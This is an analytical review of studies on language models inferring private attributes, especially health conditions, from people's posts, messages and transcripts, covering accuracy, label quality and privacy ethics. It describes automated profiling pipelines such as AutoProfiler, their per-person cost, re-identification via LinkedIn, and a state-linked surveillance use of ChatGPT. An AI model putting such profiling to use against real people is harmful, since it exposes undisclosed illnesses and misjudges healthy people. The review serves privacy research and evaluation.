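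For a given AUC, the share of flagged people who have a condition depends on its base rate. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.70, about the same as in the hospital study of depression, and an observer flags the tenth of accounts with the highest scores. In that study, one patient in six had depression. At that base rate, if the scores follow bell curves, about 40 percent of the flagged people would have the condition. For a condition that affects one person in a hundred, such as influenza in a busy week, about 3 percent would.

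## Language models that profile people from their posts

Every classifier in the hospital studies had to learn from patients whose diagnoses the researchers already knew. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, showed that general-purpose language models can infer many personal facts without such labeled examples. They gave nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, the comments of real Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. Accuracy reached about 85 percent for a model's first guess and 95 percent when it had three guesses. The researchers warned that someone could infer a person's mental health from posts and use it for stalking or political targeting, but they did not test how well the models could infer health.

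### One prompt instead of a training set

An observer using this method places a person's posts between two fixed pieces of text that explain the task and ask for guesses with reasons. The model needs no labeled examples because its training included vast amounts of writing by people in all sorts of situations. Staab and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined comment about an intersection where the writer always gets stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers commonly use that maneuver.

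Clues to an illness could work the same way. Suppose a man posts three times in a week: "soup again", "who put this many stairs in one building" and "tell the choir I'll be back when I can hit a note". He uses none of the seven expert keywords from the 2014 study. A classifier based on word counts could learn from "soup" or "stairs" only if enough ill people in its training data had used those words. A language model can combine the soup, the weakness and the lost voice to suggest a respiratory infection. The posts would not show whether he had influenza, COVID-19 or a bad cold. If he had posted only about the stairs, sore legs after a long run would be at least as likely an explanation.

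Researchers who train a classifier on known cases can measure how often it is wrong at each score and set the threshold accordingly. A general model used without this training may give a confidence of 80 percent, but that figure is of little use until somebody has compared the model's answers with the truth. The model also lacks the base rate of the illness in the group that the observer is scanning.

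### Labels made by readers

The Reddit data consisted of 520 public profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. Staab and colleagues took the comments from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal personal information. They read each profile themselves, recorded the attributes they could infer, and rated how certain they were and how hard each one was to infer. This took about 112 hours. They could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web for the hardest cases, while the models had only the comments.

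With 520 people and eight attributes, there were 4,160 facts to find. The human readers labeled 1,184 of them, or 28 percent, and rated about three quarters of those labels in the two easiest of five difficulty levels. The 85 percent accuracy applies only to facts that a human reader had worked out. At most, the study shows a model getting about 1,000 of the 4,160 facts right. It didn't test how often the models would have been right about the others.

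The people whom the readers could not label are the ones who matter for undisclosed illness. If our student's posts gave the readers no hint of flu, the readers would have no label for it, and the test would leave her out. The readers also based their labels on the same comments the models were given. If a misleading comment led a reader and a model to the same wrong answer, the test would count the model's answer as correct.

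### Invented people with planted clues

Staab and colleagues did not release their Reddit data, because it contained personal information. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) provides a public substitute, SynthPAI, in which both the people and their comments are invented. It covers the same eight attributes, so it also leaves out health.

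GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles, each with a matching writing style. Language models then played the people described in 103 simulated Reddit discussions, producing 7,823 comments. The researchers told the models to strongly reflect the profile in their comments without stating its attributes directly. GPT-4 and human readers labeled what each comment revealed, and the researchers combined the labels for each person. They kept only the labels that matched the profile, which left 1,110 labels.

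SynthPAI is useful for comparing models. Tests of 18 models on it led to the same conclusions as tests on real Reddit data, and people could barely tell its comments from real ones. It is much less useful for measuring how much real posts reveal, because its clues were deliberately written to fit the answers. Real people may go months without writing anything that reflects their income or health.

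Dropping labels when the readers' guesses didn't match the invented profiles also removed many misleading clues. Suppose an invented 45-year-old writes like a student, and the readers guess that she is 22. The researchers would discard her age label, so a model that made the same mistake would lose no points. In real posts, misleading clues are a major source of false alarms.

A synthetic test for influenza would have the same problems. A model told to play a student who has flu but doesn't say so would probably mention soup, blankets and missed lectures, whereas our student wrote about a television series and a late assignment.

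### AutoProfiler: four agents and 86 facts per person

The observer in these tests had to supply the posts and a list of attributes. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built a system that collects the posts itself and looks for any personal fact it can find, including health conditions. The system, AutoProfiler, divides the work among four agents, each a language model with its own instructions:

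- The Strategist chooses the next step and gives the other agents their instructions.
- The Retriever downloads the person's posts and comments, ten at a time.
- The Extractor infers personal facts from them and gives each fact up to three possible values, a confidence score from 1 to 5 and the supporting evidence.
- The Summarizer adds the new facts to the profile and resolves duplicates and contradictions.

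The agents repeat this cycle until no posts remain. In an example from the version that Du and colleagues published in 2026, a user keeps mentioning stand-up tours. The Extractor infers that the user is a comedian or a comedy fan, with confidence 4. After more evidence, the Summarizer narrows this to comedian, with confidence 5.

This design is better suited to finding lasting traits than a brief illness such as flu. Each fact has a type, a value, a confidence score and evidence, but no date. The agents analyze what a person wrote, but no step compares how often the person posted from week to week. If our student's only sign of illness was a drop in posting, AutoProfiler would have nothing to extract.

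Du and colleagues first ran AutoProfiler with GPT-4 on 250 very active Reddit users, who had an average of 857 posts and comments each, or roughly 36,000 words. It produced an average of 86 facts per person, which the researchers sorted into ten categories, including health. They classed 56 percent of the facts as sensitive and the rest as potentially identifying. Users who revealed more sensitive facts tended to reveal fewer identifying ones, which gives some protection to people who discuss their health under a pseudonym. However, when the researchers searched LinkedIn for the ten most identifiable users, they narrowed each to fewer than five candidates. For one user, location, occupation, education and gender left only one match.

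To test accuracy, two of the researchers independently judged 1,000 randomly chosen facts, and counted a fact as correct only if both accepted it. About 98 percent of the facts had a confidence score of 4 or 5, and both researchers accepted all of those. The published accuracies for the two lowest confidence levels, 85 and 88 percent, are puzzling because their margins of error match samples of one and two facts, and a single fact can't be 85 percent correct. These levels contain too few facts to change the overall result much.

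The check pooled all ten categories, so it gives no separate error rate for health. If, say, a tenth of the sampled facts concerned health, and the readers rejected none of those roughly 100 facts, their true rejection rate for health facts could still be as high as about 4 percent.

### Agreement with readers, not with medical records

Nobody compared these health facts with medical records. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their Reddit data has no ground truth, so the near-perfect score measures how often two readers found an inference convincing. For example, a user might complain that bread always makes her ill, and AutoProfiler might infer celiac disease. If both readers agreed, the inference would count as correct even if her doctor had ruled out celiac disease and diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome.

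The readers also judged only the facts that AutoProfiler proposed. If an illness left no trace in someone's comments, the system proposed nothing, so the readers had no error to find. The score is therefore a form of precision, with the readers' opinions treated as the truth. It does not measure recall, which is the harder part of detecting an undisclosed illness.

The health category also mixes stated and inferred facts, because the categories sort facts by topic. A user who writes "I was diagnosed with asthma" and one who posts about repeatedly losing an inhaler would both have asthma in their profiles. AutoProfiler gave 83 percent of its facts the highest confidence score. Subtle deductions would usually score lower, so many of these facts were probably close to plain statements.

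A second test used labels from outside the posts and covered 220 Twitter users: verified public figures, academics and doctoral students in computer science. The researchers first masked names, places, organizations, events and numbers in the tweets. They checked inferences about the academics and students against homepages and professional profiles. For the public figures, they gave a separate copy of GPT-4 the person's real name and had it check each inference against information from its training. Accuracy ranged from 82 to 91 percent across six models and the three groups.

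These labels are better evidence for occupation or education than for health. Academic homepages rarely list illnesses, and GPT-4 has information about a celebrity's illness only if someone has written about it. Neither source could confirm a case of flu that the person had not disclosed.

In the test, AutoProfiler with GPT-4 took about 30 seconds and 59 cents to profile a Twitter user, compared with about an hour for a human profiler. Du and colleagues estimate that it was 120 times faster and 50 times cheaper. At that price, profiling the 10,000 students in the earlier example would cost about $5,900. False alarms would remain a problem, because the lower cost doesn't make the inferences more precise.

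### Carbohydrate counts and mini-fridges

Two tests from 2026 include health and try to separate stated facts from indirect clues. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers the messages that AI assistants write for their users, not people's own posts. For example, an assistant's stored notes might show that a user has diabetes. When it books a hotel, it may leave out the diagnosis but ask for carbohydrate counts and a mini-fridge for medication, and the hotel could guess the diagnosis from those requests.

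The researchers invented ten users and chose ten sensitive attributes. Six were health conditions: type 1 diabetes, high blood pressure, pregnancy, insomnia, irritable bowel syndrome and gout. The others concerned religion and money. The assistants handled ten routine tasks, such as booking a flight or ordering a meal. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read only the assistant's message and got three guesses at the sensitive attribute. The researchers knew the right answer because they had put it in the assistant's notes.

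They also ran each task without the sensitive notes, and subtracted the rate at which the reader guessed the attribute anyway. The table gives results for all ten attributes together, under ordinary instructions and under instructions not to overshare:

| Assistant | Named it, ordinary | Reader guessed it, ordinary | Named it, cautious | Reader guessed it, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
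| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

With the cautious instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the attribute, but the reader still guessed it in about a quarter of cases. Each case had five messages and counted if the reader guessed correctly from any of them, so the rate for a single message would be lower.

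A message counted as naming diabetes only if it contained "diabetes", "diabetic", "type 1" or "T1D". One that mentioned carrying insulin and a glucose monitor onto a plane counted as a hint, although most people would consider it a disclosure. Some of the guesses in the table therefore required little inference.

Huang and colleagues show that a current model can connect practical requests to a chronic illness, but not how many people who make such requests have the illness. The invented users' other notes were unrelated to any of the sensitive attributes, so the test included few healthy people with another reason to ask for the same things. In real life, parents want a fridge for milk and dieters count carbohydrates. The test did not include flu, which would be harder to infer this way because a week in bed seldom leads to such specific requests.

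### Clues that are weak alone

Someone's posts often contain several clues that mean little individually. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), a test developed mainly at the National University of Singapore, consists of 5,000 synthetic messages built around combinations of such clues and covers eight attributes, including health. In one example, a guest asks about a cold fridge, a juice box by the bed and a list of carbohydrate grams, which together suggest diabetes.

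The researchers started with invented people, 300 of them adapted from SynthPAI. GPT-5.5 proposed clues to each person's attributes, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged how strongly they pointed to the right answer, which it could see. The researchers converted its confidence into a measure called lift:

$$L = \frac{S - b}{1 - b}$$

Here $S$ is the model's confidence in the right answer and $b$ is the confidence it would have by chance. A single clue had to score above 0 but below 0.45, and a group of two to four clues had to score at least 0.50. GPT-5.5 then wrote a message around the approved clues.

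For health, $b$ is 0.14, so a clue could count as weak if it left the model up to 53 percent confident, and a group of clues could count as revealing at 57 percent. Most clues were far below the 53 percent limit. A health clue with the median lift of 0.24 would leave the model about 35 percent confident.

In the main task, each model received the sender's true profile and instructions about which attributes to keep private, and had to find the phrases that gave those attributes away. It did not have to work out whether the sender was ill. GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the models that received only instructions and examples, with 75 out of 100 on a score that combines precision and recall. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 72 and Claude Opus 5 scored 68. The best model small enough to run on an ordinary personal computer scored 24, but an even smaller one reached about 80 after training on the task.

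A separate check came closer to attribute inference. Three other models received the clues from 500 groups without the sender's profile. Across all attributes combined, each model's first guess was right for 67 to 71 percent of the groups, compared with about 20 percent by chance. The task was easier than a real observer's, because the researchers had already picked out the clues from messages that averaged 628 words.

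Four human reviewers working without help did badly at finding the clues in 200 messages, scoring 23 compared with 60 for Claude Opus 5. Human labels are therefore likely to miss some of the clues that a model finds.

The researchers also looked for such clues in text people had written naturally. They considered 49 collections and ruled out most, 14 because they lacked usable facts about the writers. From 700 documents in six collections, they obtained only 20 groups of clues that matched independent records and passed their quality check. All 20 came from congressional speeches or Supreme Court arguments and revealed the speaker's occupation, partly because of which facts such collections record. The small number also shows how hard it is to find real writing with reliable labels, even for attributes much less private than health.

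### Removing what people had stated

Another way to separate stated from inferred facts is to delete the statements and see what a model can still infer. Khan, He and colleagues (2026) did this for age and sex in *GraphProfiler*, using 93,591 comments from 208 real Reddit users. They removed comments they had flagged as directly stating the user's age or sex, and took the labels from tags that users had attached to their own accounts.

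Their system, which uses GPT-4o, turns a person's comments into a network of people, places, activities and other concepts, with links back to the original comments. These links let it show which comments it relied on when it infers an attribute. It correctly inferred age for 81 percent of users and sex for 88 percent. A simpler method, which gives the model all the comments in one prompt as Staab and colleagues did, was right 92 percent of the time across both attributes.

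Models can infer age and sex even after the most obvious statements of them are removed. Khan and colleagues did not test inferences about health. The same approach would be valuable there, although a filter can miss some disclosures.

The researchers also took 30 users whose attributes the system had inferred correctly and deleted the comments it had relied on, typically about 3 percent of a user's history. The system still got 73 percent of the inferences right. Clues to age and sex appear throughout years of writing, so it could find others, but a week of flu might lead to only one or two remarks, and deleting them could remove all the evidence in the person's own words.

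Khan and colleagues' comparison also casts doubt on the value of AutoProfiler's four agents. Du and colleagues had reported that AutoProfiler clearly beat the one-prompt method on SynthPAI. When Khan and colleagues ran both with GPT-4o on a filtered version of that dataset, they scored almost the same, at 88.3 and 88.7 percent. On the real Reddit histories, AutoProfiler finished the task for only 144 of the 208 users, and most of the failures were on users with very long histories.

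### Newer models and the missing influenza test

GPT-4 is several generations behind GPT-6.1, which Huang and colleagues tested, so the 2023 results are weak evidence of current systems' limits. However, GPT-5, the newest model these studies used to profile real people from their posts, was only slightly better than GPT-4. In the Twitter test, GPT-5 was 89 percent accurate for public figures and 91 percent for doctoral students, compared with 86 and 90 percent for GPT-4. On SynthPAI, with the one-prompt method, GPT-5 gained between 0.4 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the attribute. Du and colleagues caution that even these gains could be inflated, because GPT-5 came out after they had built their datasets and may have been trained on some of the material.

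Newer models may still be improving at inference even though their gains on these tests are small. GPT-4 already did well on many of the attributes, and some remaining errors may be faults in the labels. A harder test could show a larger difference between models, especially in connecting scattered remarks like the man's posts about soup, stairs and choir practice.

No published study appears to have tested a language model on the posts of people who had medically confirmed influenza and never mentioned being ill. The tests that include health rely on readers' opinions or on illnesses that researchers assigned to invented people. Other researchers have compared models' inferences with what real people report about themselves, so the labels at least come from outside the posts.

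## Language models checked against people's own reports

When readers supply the labels, a language model can score well by drawing the same conclusions they would, even if the person concerned disagrees. If a teenager's friends send her kind messages all month, most readers would conclude that she feels supported, but only she can say whether she does. Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, tested language models against such first-hand answers, using the private Instagram messages of 80 American adolescents.

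Simulated people can't provide this check. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) had Claude play 240 people seeking emotional support from a chatbot, each based on a profile from a US health survey. When a separate model inferred something about these people, its first guess was right 76.5 percent of the time. But, as with SynthPAI, a model had written the messages from the same profiles used to score the guesses.

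### Eighty teenagers' Instagram messages

Ding and colleagues' participants were 12 to 18 years old and came from a larger study of depression and suicide risk, which deliberately recruited many young people at high risk. Their archives held about 2.41 million messages. The participants wrote 32 percent of these, and the people they were talking to wrote the rest. Software removed names and other identifying details, and the researchers never read the messages.

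The teenagers also completed eight questionnaires, with 45 scored questions in all, about experiences in the past month such as online bullying, belonging and lost sleep. None measured depression or any other diagnosis.

The researchers gave the models only the messages from the 30 days before a person answered. These were a small part of the 2.41 million messages, since the typical archive covered about two years. The researchers tested ten reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. To avoid sending messages to an outside company, they used only models that could run inside the study's secure computer system, which ruled out the strongest commercial models.

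Teenagers seldom write in the language of a questionnaire, so the relevant messages are hard to find. In the method that worked best overall, a model wrote everyday phrases that might relate to a question, such as a template for saying you can't sleep because you keep doing something. A search program found the messages closest to those phrases, and the model used those messages to estimate the person's score. The researchers ran each estimate five times and took the median.

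### Events and feelings

The table gives this method's results for each questionnaire. Average error is a percentage of the scale's full length. The next column is the share of teenagers the models placed in the correct quarter of the scale. The correlation shows whether people with higher predicted scores also had higher real ones. In the last column, a number below 1 means the predictions varied less than the real scores.

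| Questionnaire | Average error | Correct quarter | Correlation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad experiences with peers | 8% | 90% | 0.27 | 1.10 |
| Talking about mental health | 18% | 51% | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Discrimination | 13% | 61% | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Support from friends | 31% | 26% | −0.22 | 0.58 |
| Belonging | 24% | 31% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 17% | 51% | −0.14 | 0.45 |
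| Problematic internet use | 26% | 36% | −0.23 | 0.55 |
| Social media and sleep | 26% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.74 |

The models did best on the first three questionnaires, which ask about things that can happen in the messages themselves, such as a peer sending an insult or a friend bringing up suicidal thoughts. For the other five, the correlations were close to zero or negative. Each correlation has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2, so the negative ones may well be due to chance. Ding and colleagues conclude that the models could infer visible events better than what people felt.

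The wording of the questionnaires doesn't fit this division neatly. The discrimination questions ask whether teenagers *felt* discriminated against, and the models did fairly well on them. The support questionnaire had the largest average error, even though most of its questions ask how often a friend posted or messaged to help or to listen, which seems countable. One possible reason is that the questions covered all social media, while the models had only Instagram messages. Another is that each teenager had to decide whether a message showed that a friend was really trying to help.

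### Low error without knowing the person

The models' average error was slightly smaller for social comparison than for talking about mental health, at 17 and 18 percent. But the correlation was −0.14 for the first and 0.38 for the second. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose five students complete a questionnaire scored from 0 to 20, and two programs try to predict their scores:

| Student | Real score | Program A | Program B |
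|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 4 | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| 5 | 12 | 10 | 16 |
| Average error | | 1.2 | 4.0 |

Program A guesses the group's average for everyone and ignores what they wrote. Its average error is only 6 percent of the scale, but its guesses don't distinguish between students. Program B ranks all five students correctly, but its average error is more than three times as large because every guess is four points too high. Average error is misleading here for much the same reason that accuracy is for a rare illness.

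Even good predictions reduce the error surprisingly little. Suppose that predictions have a correlation of $r$ with the real scores, and that researchers have rescaled them to fit as closely as possible. Then

$$\frac{\text{error using the predictions}}{\text{error guessing the average for everyone}} = \sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

where "error" means the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. At 0.38, the highest correlation in the study, the ratio is 0.925, so the predictions would lower the error by less than 8 percent. Halving it would take a correlation of 0.87.

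The correct-quarter column can be misleading too. The models put 90 percent of the teenagers in the right quarter for bad experiences with peers, although the correlation was only 0.27. Most of the teenagers probably reported few such experiences, so a low guess would have been right for nearly all of them.

Language models also guess near the average in other kinds of survey. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compared models' predictions of individual people's answers with the real ones. In two datasets, the predictions typically varied about half as much as the real answers (median ratios of 0.49 and 0.58). In a third, the questions that models predicted worst were mostly ones where guessing the average answer would also have failed.

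### From private messages to public posts

Someone who sees only public accounts would usually have less to go on than these models had. A student who never mentions flu in public might still message a friend that she has a fever and can't come out. Anyone who read that message could tell she was ill. The models did best on similar tasks, so those results are weak evidence that models can infer what a person has kept quiet.

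The failures probably generalize better to public posts. Models that couldn't tell from a month of private conversations which teenagers felt they belonged are unlikely to manage it from a few dozen public posts. This isn't certain, because public posts can show sides of a person that private messages don't. The models also couldn't see the content of photos and videos, which make up much of what people post on Instagram.

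The group also matters, because teenagers at high risk of suicide may vary more than an ordinary class in how much they discuss mental health, and larger differences are easier to detect. Influenza fits neither of the study's categories. Whether a student has the virus doesn't depend on how she feels about it, but an infection doesn't take place in the messages the way an insult does.

In *Are LLMs effective psychological assessors?*, Ravenda, Bahrainian and colleagues (2025) had language models fill in the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard 21-question clinical scale, on behalf of Reddit users, based on their public posts. The users had also completed it themselves. For every possible answer to a question, the system retrieved the user's most relevant posts. The researchers compared models and search methods on 20 users, then tested the best combinations on 70 others.

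For those 70 users, the total score was off by an average of 15 to 18 percent of the scale, depending on the model and search method. The models chose the correct severity level out of four for 33 to 53 percent of users. Because 23 of the 70 had mild depression, putting everyone in that category would also have been right for 33 percent. If each person's score lay in the middle of their category, guessing 19 for everybody would give an average error of about 20 percent of the scale. The best system, which combined three others, was clearly better than a fixed guess at judging severity, but still put almost half the users in the wrong category. Some users may have written openly about depression. The researchers describe removing explicit self-diagnoses for a separate test, but not for this one.

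### PTSD severity from spoken answers

Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, studied a much larger sample of 1,437 people who had responded to the September 11 attacks on the World Trade Center, some of whom had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Each person answered on-screen questions aloud in a private room, for seven and a half minutes on average. Eleven language models used the transcripts to estimate each person's score on a 17-question PTSD checklist, which the participants had also completed.

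With a standard prompt, GPT-5's estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with people's own scores. That is somewhat higher than the 0.29 to 0.39 that *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) reports for earlier studies predicting depression scores from Facebook posts and text messages. But these participants' text was easier for a model to work with, because they were answering questions about personal challenges and the effects of the attacks. Few people's public posts answer questions like that.

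The researchers also compared GPT-5's estimates with diagnoses in medical records. The AUC was 0.75 for PTSD, 0.69 for depression and 0.64 for anxiety, so the estimates were partly specific to PTSD. The records covered any diagnosis since 2001, so some people with a diagnosis may have recovered by the time of the interview.

Two graduate students in clinical psychology rated 187 of the transcripts, after practicing on 70 others for which they learned the real scores. Their ratings correlated at 0.44 with the participants' own scores, while GPT-5's correlated at 0.59 on the same transcripts. The two students agreed with each other almost perfectly, at 0.96 on a measure where 1 is complete agreement, which shows that readers can be highly consistent and still be wrong about the person.

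This study also shows that error can fall without the estimates becoming much more informative about individuals. A version of Meta's Llama model not trained to follow instructions was off by an average of 31.8 points on a scale spanning 68 points. When the researchers rescaled its estimates to match the average and spread of the real scores, the error dropped to 9.4 points, but the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.19.

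### Missing evidence or poor reading

A model can fail because the text doesn't contain the answer, or because the model misses or misinterprets an answer that is there. Only the second kind of failure should become less common as models improve.

Some of the failures in the PTSD study clearly came from models reading the transcripts poorly. With the same transcripts and the same kind of prompt, the correlation was 0.33 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.38 for the newer o3-mini and 0.44 for GPT-5. Letting o3-mini reason for longer raised its score from 0.39 to 0.42. Averaging GPT-5's estimates with those of a much smaller model trained for this task gave 0.57, so even GPT-5's estimates left out some relevant information. Size alone didn't help beyond a certain point, as a Llama model with 405 billion parameters did no better than one with 70 billion.

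When Ding and colleagues searched the messages with everyday phrases instead of the questionnaire's own wording, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.38 for talking about mental health, from 0.12 to 0.31 for discrimination and from 0.09 to 0.27 for bad experiences with peers. It went from −0.16 to −0.22 for support from friends and from 0.11 to −0.14 for social comparison. Everyday phrases seem to have helped mainly where the messages recorded what the question was about.

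To see how the models used this evidence, the researchers analyzed 204 of their reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Half came from estimates with low error and half from estimates with high error. Such traces may not fully reflect how a model reached its answer, but they show recognizable mistakes:

- One model counted friends' disclosures of suicidal thoughts together with the participant's own. It predicted 3.5 out of 4 for talking about mental health, and the real score was 0.
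- Another found friends listening and offering practical help, and predicted 3.8 out of 4 for support. The participant had answered 0.
- A third took affectionate messages as proof of belonging and predicted the maximum of 7, when the real score was 2.

The first model had the right messages but confused who was speaking about whom, a mistake that a better model could avoid. In the other two cases, the models understood the messages well enough, but the messages didn't show how the participant saw them. A stronger model might find clues elsewhere in the archive, if any exist.

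Another trace involved both kinds of failure. The model looked for signs that social media made a participant anxious or kept them from other activities. It found none and predicted 0, but the real score was 3.33 out of 4. The evidence was missing, and the model treated its absence as a "no", even though its instructions allowed it to answer that the evidence was insufficient. A better model might decline to answer in such cases and so make fewer false claims about people, but it would not learn any more about them.

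Some disagreements between a model's estimates and people's own reports may come from errors in the reports. In the PTSD study, GPT-5's estimates were related to the cost of people's mental health care even after the researchers accounted for people's own scores, so the transcripts contained relevant information that the checklist had missed. A laboratory test for influenza wouldn't depend on how people judge their own experience, though it has errors of its own.

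The student with flu left no clues to it in her words, so even a stronger model would need her posting history or her friends' posts to detect it. None of these studies tested whether a model could detect an illness from such data.

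## Whether language models should be tested for this ability

To find out whether a language model could detect an illness like our student's, researchers would have to collect people's health records and months of their posts. Whether that intrusion is justified depends partly on whether they measure capability, which is how accurately a model can infer an illness, or compliance, which is whether it agrees to try when asked. Testing compliance alone wouldn't measure capability, because a model may refuse to make an inference it is capable of, or answer by guessing. Developers could act on either finding by training a model to refuse, or to respond that posts about a television series don't show whether the writer had flu.

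### Cheap profiling and who might use it

The first argument for testing is that profiling people has become easier and cheaper. The 2014 classifier needed clinic records and a lot of reading by hand, while AutoProfiler profiled a Twitter user for 59 cents. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) warns that powerful models have become much easier and cheaper to get, which helps people automate attacks on privacy.

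A cheap inference can be useful to somebody even if it isn't very accurate. Suppose a model had the accuracy of the imagined classifier that scanned 10,000 students, and cost as much per person as AutoProfiler. Each correct identification would cost about $66 and come with five or six false ones. Someone who only wanted to avoid ill people might accept that error rate, though a doctor couldn't.

In one documented case, people linked to a state used a language model to help monitor social media. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) cites an OpenAI report about accounts that the company banned in February 2025 and attributed to China. Their operators had used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool meant to find human rights demonstrations and pass the results to Chinese authorities. This shows that such users exist, but not that they want health data, since the tool was looking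 for protests.

Other possible uses are hypothetical. An employer might screen applicants for depression, or a life insurer might look for signs of diabetes in people who left it off their forms. An abusive former partner might want to know whether a woman is pregnant. The insurer would scan thousands of strangers, while the former partner would have one target and would already know her habits and friends.

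People usually protect themselves against all of this by not mentioning their illness. If a model can infer it from stray remarks, posting rates and friends' complaints, staying silent no longer protects them, and they may never find out. Bodnar and colleagues raised this worry about HIV, though their evidence on people who kept quiet came from 18 flu patients. With test results, people who want to hide an illness could learn whether staying silent still protects them.

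### What right and wrong guesses cost

Suppose the employer screened 1,000 applicants with a classifier about as accurate as the one in the hospital study of depression, and rejected the 100 with the highest scores. If one applicant in six had depression, as in that study, about 40 of the 100 would be rejected because of a condition they had kept private. The other 60 wouldn't have depression, and couldn't correct the mistake unless somebody told them about it.

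Inferring illness from people's posts is still harmful when accuracy is low, but much of the harm shifts to healthy people. A false rumor that someone has a stigmatized condition such as HIV could end a relationship or get them fired, just as a true one could.

Language models may make wrong guesses more dangerous because they give reasons. Older classifiers produced a score, but a language model can write a paragraph explaining why a man's posts about soup, trouble with the stairs and a missed choir practice suggest that he is ill. That explanation may be convincing even if he was only tired. Two readers who had no medical records for comparison accepted nearly every AutoProfiler inference they checked.

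Influenza is a poor example of these harms, because few people would be hurt if a stranger learned they had it. A model that could detect flu might also fail to detect HIV or early pregnancy, which leave different traces in posts. The case for testing is therefore stronger for conditions that people have reason to hide, but good data on those conditions is also the hardest to get.

### Does an inference from public posts violate privacy?

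Some privacy researchers hold that drawing a statistical conclusion about someone does not in itself violate their privacy. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a smoker, Mr. S. Medical research has shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that Mr. S smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk. The research used no data about him, because scientists established the link before he was born. If their finding violated his privacy, all science of this kind would violate privacy too.

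They were defending the US Census Bureau, which planned to protect people's answers to the 2020 census by adding random noise to the published figures. Critics had found that someone could still use the noisy figures to predict voters' race or ethnicity from their names and addresses, about as accurately as before. Bun and colleagues replied that this was how the method was supposed to work. It meets a standard called differential privacy:

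$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

$D$ and $D'$ are two versions of a dataset that differ in one person's record, $M$ is the procedure that turns the data into published figures, and $S$ is any set of possible results. When $\varepsilon$ is small, each result is almost as likely with that person's record as without it. The figures can reveal a pattern in the population but very little that depends on whether any one person took part. According to *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), an unwanted inference is a privacy breach only if including the person's information in the dataset caused it.

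*Inferential or Differential* (2012) objects that this standard leaves people exposed to accurate guesses. Suppose a survey finds 1,000 people with an unusual habit, 900 of whom have a certain illness. The publisher adds noise that typically changes each count by about ten, and releases 1,008 and 893. Nobody can tell from these figures whether a particular person took part. But the ratio is still 89 percent, so anyone who knows that a neighbor has the habit can be fairly sure that the neighbor has the illness.

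Both sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether the neighbor has been wronged, and by whom. Bun and colleagues make a good case that the publisher did nothing wrong. But their example begins after somebody has been told that Mr. S smokes, and they don't discuss how that person found out.

To infer that our student is ill, an observer needs both her posts and a general pattern, such as a tendency for people with flu to post less. Researchers could learn the pattern from other people without affecting her privacy. But the observer would still have to go through her account. That step matters most for her, and the argument about census figures doesn't show that it is acceptable.

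Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting, which cover what kind of information is shared, who receives it and on what terms. A roommate who notices that a student has gone quiet online, concludes that she is ill and brings her soup is acting as roommates are expected to. An insurer that drew the same conclusion from the same posts and raised her premium would violate the expectations under which she posted.

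The two views differ most clearly over friends' posts. If a model inferred her flu entirely from her friends' complaints, it would use hardly any of her own data beyond the friendships themselves. This would barely count as a breach by the differential-privacy standard, but it could be a serious one under contextual integrity, because the insurer would still have learned about her health from people who never meant to inform the insurer.

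Contextual integrity suits the problem better, but it is harder to apply because it depends on shared norms. People may not yet have any for a program that reads years of posts in seconds.

### How people react to inferences about themselves

People can't easily form norms against a kind of inference they don't realize is possible. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short comments from SynthPAI and asked which of eight personal attributes a language model could infer from each. Participants recognized the one attribute each comment gave away 48 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for random answers. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60 percent, and worst on occupation, at 21 percent. Health was not one of the attributes.

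The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28 percent of their rewrites worked, compared with 50 percent of ChatGPT's. One participant tried to hide an education level by deleting "career-wise" but left in "MBA". Rewording a comment was the most common strategy and the least successful, because it often left the clue in place. Making the comment vaguer worked more often, although that finding comes from only 14 examples.

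Careful wording therefore doesn't reliably protect people, even when they know what they are trying to hide. It wouldn't help our student, because the only clue to her illness was what she didn't post.

About 44 percent of participants were at least slightly concerned about all four comments they saw, and 28 percent weren't concerned about any. These figures are hard to interpret because participants knew the survey was about privacy, which may have raised their concern, and were judging invented comments, which may have lowered it.

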